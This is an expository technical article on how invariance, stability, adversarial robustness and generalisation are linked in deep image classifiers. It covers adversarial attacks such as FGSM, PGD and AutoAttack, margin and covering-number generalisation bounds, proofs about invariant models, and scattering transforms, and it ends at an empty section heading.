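# How invariance, adversarial robustness and generalisation are linked in deep networks

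## What invariance, stability, robustness and generalisation mean

A deep neural network is a function that chains many simple layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the research described here concerns image classification, where the network takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a collection of examples. Generalisation is how well the network does on pictures outside that collection. Invariance means that its output stays the same when the picture changes in a way that doesn't affect the label. Adversarial robustness means that its answer stays the same even when somebody deliberately picks the most damaging small change.

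Whether invariance, stability, robustness and generalisation go together depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and the literature uses most of them in more than one way. A common view is that they go together because a good network discards the input information it does not need.

The example used throughout is a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the picture, $y$ its label, $f(x)$ the network's answer, and $\Phi(x)$ the network's scores or the values in some hidden layer, which researchers call a representation of the picture.

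### Invariance and stability

Shift the frog two pixels to the left. The output is invariant to shifts if no shift of any picture alters it. In the notation of *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013), the condition is

$$\Phi(g \cdot x) = \Phi(x) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } x,$$

where $G$ is a group of transformations, meaning a set whose members one can chain together and undo without leaving the set. The pictures that one can reach from $x$ in this way form its orbit, and an invariant function gives the whole orbit a single value. An equivariant function instead changes in a predictable way, in the simplest case $\Phi(g \cdot x) = g \cdot \Phi(x)$. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position, behaves roughly like this: shift the frog and the map of filter responses shifts with it. Pooling,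 for instance averaging that map over all positions, then gives a number that does not depend on where the frog sits. (Signal engineers traditionally say "translation invariant" for what is here equivariant, a trap for readers that *Geometric deep learning* (2016) flags.)

Stretching the frog slightly also leaves its label unchanged, but exact invariance to small stretches is too strong a requirement. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) points out that small stretches do not form a group, because they add up to large ones. An output that stayed exactly the same under every small stretch would therefore have to stay the same under every large one. The usual substitute is stability, which lets the output change by at most a constant times the size of the deformation. That size can be measured by how unevenly the deformation moves the pixels. A pure shift moves them all equally, so its size is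 zero and stability requires exact invariance to it.

A different kind of stability concerns arbitrary changes $r$ to the pixel values:

$$\|\Phi(x + r) - \Phi(x)\| \le L \, \|r\|.$$

The smallest $L$ that works for all $x$ and $r$ is the Lipschitz constant. The norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs) gives the local version near a particular picture.

Shift invariance and stability in a norm are very different requirements. Stability in a norm limits the effect of small changes in every direction but guarantees little about large ones. Shifts form only a two-dimensional family in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so invariance to them leaves almost every direction unconstrained, but it does cover large changes. For example, shifting a picture of fine black and white stripes by one pixel can turn every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which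 is the largest possible change in pixel values.

The literature mostly uses three norms to measure the size of a change to an input. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is about 1.74 if all 3,072 values move by 8/255. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A network that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another.

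### Accuracy, with and without an adversary

Invariance and stability are properties of the function alone. One can check them without knowing a single correct label. Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test pictures that the network classifies correctly, does need labels, and so does the generalisation gap, the error on test data minus the error on training data. For the adversarial case, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the robust error as

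$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{ f(x + \Delta) \neq y \} \Big),$$

the share of pictures for which at least one change within the budget $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is one minus this. Because $\Delta = 0$ is among the allowed changes, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Margin connects the two groups of ideas. The word can mean the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the answer flips, or the top score's lead over the next. If the lead is $m$, and a perturbation can change it by at most $L$ times the perturbation's size, then no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the answer. A small Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the lead is not also very small.

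A network that answers "frog" to every input shows how little these properties guarantee by themselves. It is invariant to every transformation, its Lipschitz constant is zero, and no attack can change its answer. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally represented in both the training set and the test set, so the network is 10% accurate on each, which is no better than chance, and its generalisation gap is exactly zero. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result in practice. Small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. Studies that report greater invariance, a smaller Jacobian or a smaller generalisation gap therefore need to report accuracy as well, because none of these shows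 that a network is accurate.

### Accurate networks that tiny changes defeat

High accuracy does not guarantee stability either. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from the expectation that a network which generalises well will be unaffected by changes too small to alter what the picture shows. They took a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network classify $x + r$ as $l$ while keeping all pixel values in range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss for label $l$.

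Small, deliberately chosen distortions changed the network's answer on every sample tested. AlexNet, then a leading network for the large ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled a series of pictures "ostrich" after changes too small to see, averaging about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network had a test error of 1.64%, yet distortions averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

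The same adversarial examples often fooled separately trained networks too. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half, trained networks on each half, and built adversarial examples for a network trained on one half. When amplified to a distortion of 0.1, these examples caused errors 98% of the time in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 43% of the time in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

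Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. The paper stresses that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a bound this large only allows for enormous instability and does not prove that any exists.

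How can a network generalise so well and fail so easily? Their tentative answer was that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so that test sets hardly ever contain one, yet lie close to nearly every picture, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed something simpler. Suppose that the score is linear, $w^\top x$, with one weight per input value. An adversary who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best to move each one in the direction of its weight's sign, $\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then grows by

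$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight. For the frog, let $m$ be 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ be 8/255. The shift is $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$, enough to overturn any lead below that. If the same changes had random signs and all weights were equal in size, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. So the account explains why noise is nearly harmless, and it also dissolves much of the puzzle about generalisation. Ordinary variation in photographs almost never lines up thousands of tiny changes with the signs of the weights, so a test set gives no warning.

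Real networks are not linear, though many consist of linear pieces joined together. Goodfellow and colleagues supported their linear account by moving along the adversarial direction and finding that wrong answers persisted over wide, continuous stretches, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered like the rational numbers. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which a picture and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, and the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict claim that the network is linear over the whole path. It is less clear that it rules out the argument that many small input changes add up to a large change in output, since a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ. The safest reading is that linearity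 in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples, but how closely deep networks approximate it is uncertain.

### Attacks, defences and how to read a robustness figure

The linear account led to an attack that needs little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$ and takes a single step to $x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed to any input value. This is the worst possible $\ell_\infty$ change within the budget for a linear classifier of two classes, but it may not be for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after any step that exceeds the budget, moves the picture back within it.

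Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training minimises over the weights $\theta$ the loss at the worst allowed perturbation,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big),$$

and in practice an attack such as PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem for each batch of pictures. The choice of attack matters. With FGSM at large budgets, their networks merely overfitted to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD. It matters just as much in evaluation. At a budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An attack can only miss adversarial examples that exist, so every measured robust accuracy is a ceiling on the true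 one. Some papers use the term for accuracy under one fixed PGD attack, a looser quantity than the formula for robust error.

The upper bound that an attack gives on a model's robustness can be far too high if the model has obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attack and make the model look much more robust than it is. This happens when a defence adds a step with no usable derivative, or when it randomises its input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using fairly simple remedies such as replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or averaging gradients over the randomness. They also listed warning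 signs, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, or random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that this list misses some cases and so cannot serve as a conclusive test.

The usual response is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions has a new loss function because the usual loss is sensitive to the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes none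 of the network's answers, but it can make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero, so that plain PGD makes no progress. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

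A robust accuracy figure means little without its norm, budget and protocol. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a lighter run of AutoAttack gave values about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, which is a tolerable difference. Changing the budget can have a much larger effect. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one fast training method has a robust accuracy of 43% at a budget of 8/255 and zero at 12/255.

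### Counting what a representation keeps

The idea of discarding unneeded information calls for a measure of information. The mutual information between two random variables $X$ and $Z$ is

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)},$$

the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Suppose that pictures come from four equally likely classes, frog, bird, ship and lorry, and that the object stands on the left or the right with equal chance, whatever the class. If nothing else varies, a picture holds 3 bits: 2 for the class and 1 for the side. The side is a nuisance, a variation that carries no information about the label. A representation that keeps only the class has 2 bits about the input and 2 about the label. One that keeps the side, and whether the object is an animal or a vehicle, also has 2 bits about the input but only 1 about the label. Both discard the same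 amount, and only the second has thrown away something it needed. (The information bottleneck is the aim of reaching the first kind.)

Mutual information does not measure distance. Multiplying every number in a representation by 1,000 leaves the mutual information unchanged but increases the Lipschitz constant a thousandfold. An argument that a network is harder to attack because it keeps fewer bits therefore needs a further premise relating bits to distances in pixel space.

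### Too sensitive and too invariant

Whether a network is wrong to discard something depends on the correct label, which somebody has to supply for a picture outside any dataset. The literature calls the source of that label the oracle, $\mathcal{O}$, which in practice is human judgement. A network $f$ can fail in two ways when a picture of a frog, $x$, is changed into $x^*$. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the kind that Szegedy and colleagues found, a small change leaves a frog in the picture but switches the network's answer to "ship", so $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ although $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the change turns the frog into a bird but the network still answers "frog", so $f(x^*) = f(x)$ although $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$. Such insensitivity to changes that matter is called excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance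 Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the concept and allowed changes of any size; Tramèr and colleagues restrict it to changes within a budget.

The formula for robust error guards against only one of these failures. It requires the original label $y$ everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the picture, which assumes that nothing in that region deserves another label. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns the frog into something else according to the oracle. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a network that satisfies the formula must still label the changed picture a frog, which the oracle counts as an error. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, larger changes may still fool the network while leaving the picture a frog, because pixel norms rank changes differently from people. A distance measure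 that always agreed with the oracle would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because one could then label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### Three claims, and what could settle them

The common view contains three claims that need separate tests.

The claim that invariance helps generalisation usually means that, among networks that fit the training data, those invariant to nuisances do better on new data. For example, a shift-invariant network that has learned one frog has learned every shifted copy. The claim has to be limited to networks that fit the training data because the all-frog network, which labels every image "frog", is completely invariant but does not generalise. The benefit also depends on whether the transformation preserves the label. Rotating a picture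 of a frog usually does, but a half turn changes a 6 into a 9.

Invariance to a few large changes in the input need not make a network robust to every small change, which weakens the claim that invariance helps robustness. The claim is more plausible if the network is invariant to many nuisances at once, but the risk of excessive invariance then grows too.

Early results were mixed on whether robustness and generalisation go together. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%. But Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) also reports that adversarial training often lowers ordinary test accuracy.

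Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has different limits. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, but trained networks may not meet them, and a proven upper bound on error can be far too loose to explain anything. Experiments that train networks with and without some ingredient can show cause and effect, but only for the dataset, architecture and budget used. Adversarial training also changes many things in a network at once, so the effect may not come from the property that the experimenters had in mind. Comparisons across many trained networks cover a wider range of cases, but they yield only correlations, and a third factor such as size or length of training may drive both quantities. In any measurement of robustness, one successful attack refutes a defence, but no finite list of failed attacks establishes it, as Athalye and colleagues describe. Comparisons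 with people are slow and expensive, and the answers depend on how the experimenter puts the question, but they are the only direct evidence of how people label altered pictures. The other methods assume that the original label still holds.

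## Proofs that stability and invariance improve generalisation

The proofs start from the fact that if a network is stable and a training picture lies well inside the region where the answer is right, new pictures close to it get the same answer. They then bound the generalisation gap by counting the separate neighbourhoods that pictures can fall into. Invariance lowers the count, because a frog on the left and the same frog on the right no longer need separate neighbourhoods.

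### A safe radius around each picture

The rule that no perturbation smaller than $m/L$ can change the answer has a short proof. Let class $y$ have the top score at a picture $x$, with a lead of $m_j(x) = \Phi_y(x) - \Phi_j(x)$ over a rival class $j$. If every lead is at least $m$ at $x$, and every lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, then for any perturbation $r$

$$m_j(x + r) \;\ge\; m_j(x) - L\|r\| \;\ge\; m - L\|r\|.$$

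The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|r\| < m/L$, so class $y$ stays on top.

Say that the frog scores 5 for "frog" and 3 for the runner-up, "bird", and that $L$ is 4 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The safe radius is $2/4 = 0.5$. A change that moves all 3,072 values by the same amount has to move each by about 2.3/255 to reach that length. The usual budget of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, well outside the guarantee, and $L$ would have to fall below about 1.15 to cover it. (Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't help, since $m$ and $L$ both grow tenfold.)

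In practice, it is hard to find a valid $L$ small enough to be useful. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid value, but the product assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the layers before it stretched most. For AlexNet the product was roughly 790,000. A lead is a difference of two scores, which can add another factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a lead of 10 would guarantee a radius of about 0.000009. That guarantee is correct but too small to be useful, because one step of one colour value in an image file is 0.004. Whether a network can fit its training data with a small $L$ depends on its size, which is the subject of the law of robustness.

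The certificate is a proof about robustness only, and it holds just as well around a picture that the network gets wrong.

### From a safe radius to test error

Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap by the richness of the set of functions that a model could compute. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, survey measures of this richness and conclude that they generally fail to explain why deep networks generalise despite having far more weights than training examples. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, instead study the function that training produces and how much its loss varies near the training examples.

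Divide the space of labelled pictures into $K$ cells, without looking at the training set. A learning algorithm is $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if, whenever a training example and any other possible example share a cell, the network's losses on the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a difference in loss, not an attack budget.) If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the $n$ training examples are independent draws, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

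$$|\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}| \;\le\; \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where test loss means the expected loss on a new example.

The proof separates two reasons why the training loss can differ from the expected loss. First, a new example's loss can differ from the loss of training examples in the same cell, but by at most $\varepsilon$. Second, the training set may contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others. The cell counts follow a multinomial distribution, and a standard inequality bounds the total mismatch between observed shares and true probabilities by the square-root term. Each unit of mismatch adds at most $M$ to the gap between the two losses.

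If every training picture has a margin of at least $\gamma$, meaning that it lies at least that far from the decision boundary, the cells can be chosen to be less than $\gamma$ across and to contain a single label each. A new example in the same cell as a training picture then has the same label and gets the same answer, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The number of cells is the number of classes times the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ that cover all the pictures. The value of $\gamma$ is known only after training, but Xu and Mannor show that allowing for this adds only a logarithmic term.

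For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with error rate as the loss and 99% confidence, the bound limits the gap to 17 percentage points with 1,000 cells and 53 points with 10,000. Beyond about 36,000 cells, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the gap. The bound is therefore informative only when the average cell holds several training images.

This kind of robustness differs from adversarial robustness because a training picture may sit right at the edge of its cell, and the network's answer may change just across that edge. The definition also requires only that losses within a cell be similar, so they can all be large. For example, the all-frog network is $(10, 0)$-robust, with one cell per label. The theorem correctly limits its gap to about 2 points, even though its error is 90%.

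Xu and Mannor show that a weaker notion of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalise as the training set grows. This equivalence does not hold for the $(K, \varepsilon)$ version. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may not come from a robust algorithm.

These bounds are loose when $K$ is large. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) calls them generally not tight, because the covering numbers can be very large. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on $\sqrt{K}$ by replacing the uniform inequality for the cell counts with one that uses the observed data. This helps if real images fall into few of the possible cells. It does less for the other term, $\varepsilon$, which is still large if the network's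 loss varies a lot within a cell.

### Bounding the margin with the Jacobian

Training pushes scores apart, but the cell argument needs distance between a picture and the boundary. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, connect the two through the Jacobian. The change in the scores between two pictures equals the average Jacobian on the line between them, multiplied by the difference of the pictures. A network therefore stretches distances by at most the largest Jacobian norm on the way (the spectral norm, meaning the greatest stretch in any direction). If $J$ is the largest such norm within distance $\gamma$ of a training picture whose lead is $m$, the margin $\gamma$ satisfies

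$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,J}.$$

The published theorem gives a radius twice as large as the formula above, because its proof uses a length of 1 for a vector of length 2. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and two scores, $x$ and $-x$. Its decision boundary is at $x = 0$, so the point $x = 1$ is at distance 1 from it. The formula above gives this distance, but the published theorem gives 2.

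Suppose now that the pictures lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ inside pixel space, which balls of radius $\rho$ can cover with $(C/\rho)^k$ of them for some constant $C$. With $N$ classes the bound becomes

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2 \cdot N \,(2C/\gamma)^k}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A larger margin helps a lot because $\gamma$ enters with the power $k$. The factor of two matters for the same reason, since halving $\gamma$ at $k = 10$ multiplies the first term by 32. The power $k$ also makes the bound hard to use. If $2C/\gamma$ is 10, each dimension of the surface needs ten cells. With ten classes and 50,000 pictures, three dimensions give 10,000 cells and a limit of about 53 percentage points. The bound is already vacuous at four dimensions, and photographs of a single class, such as frogs, surely vary in more than four ways.

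The bound's main advantage is that it depends on depth and the number of weights only through the Jacobian. Older bounds used the Frobenius norm of each layer's weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, five square layers of width 784 whose rows are perpendicular and of length 1 preserve every distance, so their spectral norms multiply to 1, but their Frobenius norms are 28 each and multiply to about 17 million. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, with the length of each row of weights held at 1. Training accuracy was almost perfect, and the deeper and wider networks had better test accuracy, the opposite of what the Frobenius bounds suggest. As the networks grew, the largest Jacobian norm at the training digits fell but the largest at the test digits rose, so only a bound that evaluates the Jacobian near the training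 data fits the result.

They also added a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm at the training pictures. For a convolutional network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, test accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.2%, and on all 50,000 from 87.4% to 89.0%. The ImageNet results need more care:

| 18-layer network on ImageNet | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.8% | 28.3% | 61.5 |
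| No augmentation, Jacobian penalty | 59.5% | 35.7% | 23.8 |
| Augmentation | 59.9% | 46.8% | 13.1 |
| Augmentation, Jacobian penalty | 59.5% | 47.5% | 12.0 |

Without augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures), the penalty cut the gap by 38 points, but 30 of those came from worse training accuracy and only 7 from better test accuracy. With augmentation, it did very little. These experiments are decent evidence that penalising the Jacobian can improve test accuracy, mostly when data are scarce, but weaker evidence for the proof's explanation. The penalty constrains the Jacobian only at the training pictures, whereas the theorem requires it to be small throughout a ball around each one. The penalty may instead help by making the training data harder to memorise.

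### Fewer cells through invariance

*Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applies the cell argument to exactly invariant networks. It treats the space of pictures as a base set combined with $T$ transformations that preserve the label. For example, the base set might contain centred objects, and the transformations might be shifts. An invariant network gives the same output for a base picture and its $T$ transformed copies, so a cell of the base set and all its transformed copies count as one cell, and only the base set needs covering.

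How much this reduces the bound depends on geometry. If the transformed copies of the base set lie so far apart that no ball of radius $\gamma/2$ touches two of them, and no transformation brings two pictures closer together, then covering the full space takes at least $T$ times as many balls as covering the base set. The main term of the bound then shrinks by a factor of at least $\sqrt{T}$. For 16 by 16 pictures with shifts that wrap around the edges, $T$ is 256 and the factor is 16. Adding quarter turns raises $T$ to 1,024 and the factor to 32.

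The conditions can fail in two ways. A cross or a circle looks the same after a quarter turn, so invariance to quarter turns does not reduce the number of cells needed for such images. A change small enough to keep the image within the same ball needs no extra cell either, because stability already handles it. Invariance thus complements stability, and contributes most for changes that are large in pixel terms but do not alter the label.

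The saving is also small compared with the exponential growth in the number of cells with dimension. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 wrap-around shifts. In the example with ten cells per dimension, dividing the cell count by 1,024 has about the same effect as removing three dimensions, which is enough to make the bound useful at $k = 6$ but not at $k = 20$.

$\sqrt{T}$ is a ratio between two upper limits on the generalisation gap. If one limit is 80 points and the other 5, the true gaps could both be 4. The comparison also holds the margin fixed, though enforcing shift invariance can reduce it. So the theorem makes a benefit plausible but doesn't prove that any particular network will generalise better.

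Sokolić and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST digits rotated in steps of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, so that $T$ was 2, 4 or 8. Their invariant network ran every rotated copy of a digit through the same layers and averaged the results. It was more accurate than the ordinary network at every training-set size, and the ratios of the two networks' generalisation gaps roughly followed $\sqrt{T}$. The ordinary network did worse than predicted with few examples and better than predicted with many, perhaps because it had partly learned the invariance from the data. As a control, they averaged each digit over all its rotations beforehand, and the invariant network's advantage disappeared.

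On CIFAR-10, penalising differences between the network's outputs for an image and for a shifted or flipped copy raised test accuracy from 76.7% to 79.1% with 5,000 training images, and from 93.7% to 94.5% with 50,000. Averaging the unpenalised network's predictions over about 80 altered copies of each test image raised accuracy nearly as much, to 78.4% and 94.3% respectively.

### When a symmetry must help, and when it hurts

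One can prove outright that averaging helps. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) compare test errors directly, because the smaller upper bounds that earlier results gave for invariant models don't establish a benefit. There may be none, for instance, if ordinary training already finds nearly invariant solutions.

Take any predictor $f$, here with a numerical output, and average it over all the transformations in a group: $\bar f(x)$ is the mean of $f(g \cdot x)$. The average is invariant. The remainder, $f^\perp = f - \bar f$, averages to zero over the transformed copies of any input. Let the label be $y = f^*(x)$ plus independent noise with mean zero, and assume two things:

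- The true function $f^*$ is invariant.
- Transforming an input does not change how likely it is to occur.

Under the second assumption, the product of an invariant function and a remainder like $f^\perp$ averages to zero. The error of $f$ splits into $(f^* - \bar f) - f^\perp$, an invariant part and a remainder, so their squares simply add, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - f(x))^2 - \mathbb{E}\,(y - \bar f(x))^2 = \mathbb{E}\, f^\perp(x)^2.$$

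Averaging therefore lowers the expected squared error by exactly the amount by which $f$ fails to be invariant. This reduction is positive unless $f$ is already invariant. The result holds even when $f$ is a deep network. The same argument works for equivariant targets if we undo the transformation on the output before averaging.

Elesedy and Zaidi then calculate the gain for linear regression with $d$ independent Gaussian inputs, fitted by least squares. With $n > d + 1$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gain is

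$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in weight space that the symmetry rules out. Let $d$ be 100, $n$ be 201 and $\sigma^2$ be 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all the weights must be equal, so $\dim A$ is 99 and the gain is 0.99, out of a total error of 1.00 above the noise. If the target merely ignores the sign of one input, $\dim A$ is 1 and the gain is 0.01. So the benefit depends less on whether a symmetry exists than on how much of the model's freedom it removes. More data shrink it, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Close to $n = d$, where least squares is at its most erratic, the expected gain is infinite.

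This is the firmest proof that invariance improves generalisation, but it covers only squared error, not the share of correct answers, and it compares a predictor only with its own average. A network with the symmetry built in from the start may learn a different invariant function, and the theorem does not guarantee that this function generalises better than the ordinary network.

The same decomposition gives the price of a symmetry that does not hold. If the true function has a non-invariant part $f^{*\perp}$, every invariant predictor $h$ satisfies

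$$\mathbb{E}\,(f^*(x) - h(x))^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\, f^{*\perp}(x)^2,$$

however many examples it trains on. Imagine telling sixes from nines, with targets $+1$ and $-1$, where a half turn maps each six onto an equally likely nine. The true function averages to zero over every such pair, so no predictor that is invariant to half turns can do better than answering 0 every time.

Assuming a symmetry that is only mildly violated can still reduce error. In the regression with 100 inputs, suppose that the inputs are not quite interchangeable and that $\mathbb{E}\, f^{*\perp}(x)^2$ is 0.05. Averaging then adds 0.05 to the error and removes $99/(n - 101)$. With $n = 201$ examples, averaging clearly helps. The two effects are equal at 2,081 examples, and beyond that averaging increases the error.

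### Stability to deformation in scattering transforms

The group argument does not cover the slight stretches and bends that separate one frog from another. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, constructs a representation that is stable to them by design. Treat a picture as a function $x(u)$ of position $u$. A deformation moves each point by a displacement $\tau(u)$ and produces $x_\tau(u) = x(u - \tau(u))$. For pictures that fit within a fixed bounded region, Mallat asks for a shift-invariant $\Phi$ and a constant $C$ such that

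$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_\tau)\| \;\le\; C\,\|x\|\,\Big(\sup_u |\nabla\tau(u)| + \sup_u |H\tau(u)|\Big).$$

This is the stability to deformations defined earlier, with an extra term. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures the unevenness of the deformation, and the extra term $H\tau$, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly that unevenness varies. For a uniform stretch of 1%, the gradient is 0.01 and $H\tau$ is zero, so the representation moves by at most $0.01\,C\|x\|$, even though some points in a picture 1,000 pixels wide move by 10 pixels relative to others.

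Shift invariance alone does not guarantee this stability. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and the strengths of these waves stay the same when the picture shifts. But a 1% stretch changes every wave's frequency by 1%. The resulting change grows in proportion to the frequency, so no single $C$ works for all frequencies.

Scattering replaces endless waves with wavelets, which are short wave packets at several scales and orientations. High-frequency wavelets respond to a wide band, so a 1% shift in frequency barely changes their response. Each response map still shifts with the picture, and averaging it over all positions gives zero because a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel. Scattering therefore takes the absolute value before averaging over a window. The averaging blurs fine detail in the absolute values, so the transform also applies a second round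 of wavelets to them, takes absolute values again and averages. Further rounds repeat these steps. The result is a convolutional network with fixed filters instead of learned ones.

Mallat proves that the windowed transform is stable to deformations and becomes fully shift-invariant in the limit as the window grows. It also never increases the distance between two pictures, and with suitable wavelets it preserves each picture's norm, so it cannot achieve stability by mapping everything to zero. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017) proves a similar stability for a family of multilayer convolutional representations, in which sensitivity to shifts falls in inverse proportion to the scale of the last pooling layer. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) obtains a stability bound without the second-derivative term for a different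 shift-invariant construction.

Scattering does not by itself make a classifier adversarially robust. It never increases distances, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and a linear classifier on top has a certified radius equal to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. But scattering may shrink distances, including those between images of different classes. If a frog and a bird end up 0.1 apart after the transform, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 0.1, however different the two photographs were. Scattering does not guarantee better generalisation either. It maps slightly deformed copies of a frog image close together, so covering the transformed images may take fewer cells, but this lowers test error only if the deformations preserve the label and the classes stay apart.

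## Proofs that robustness can cost accuracy, data or model size

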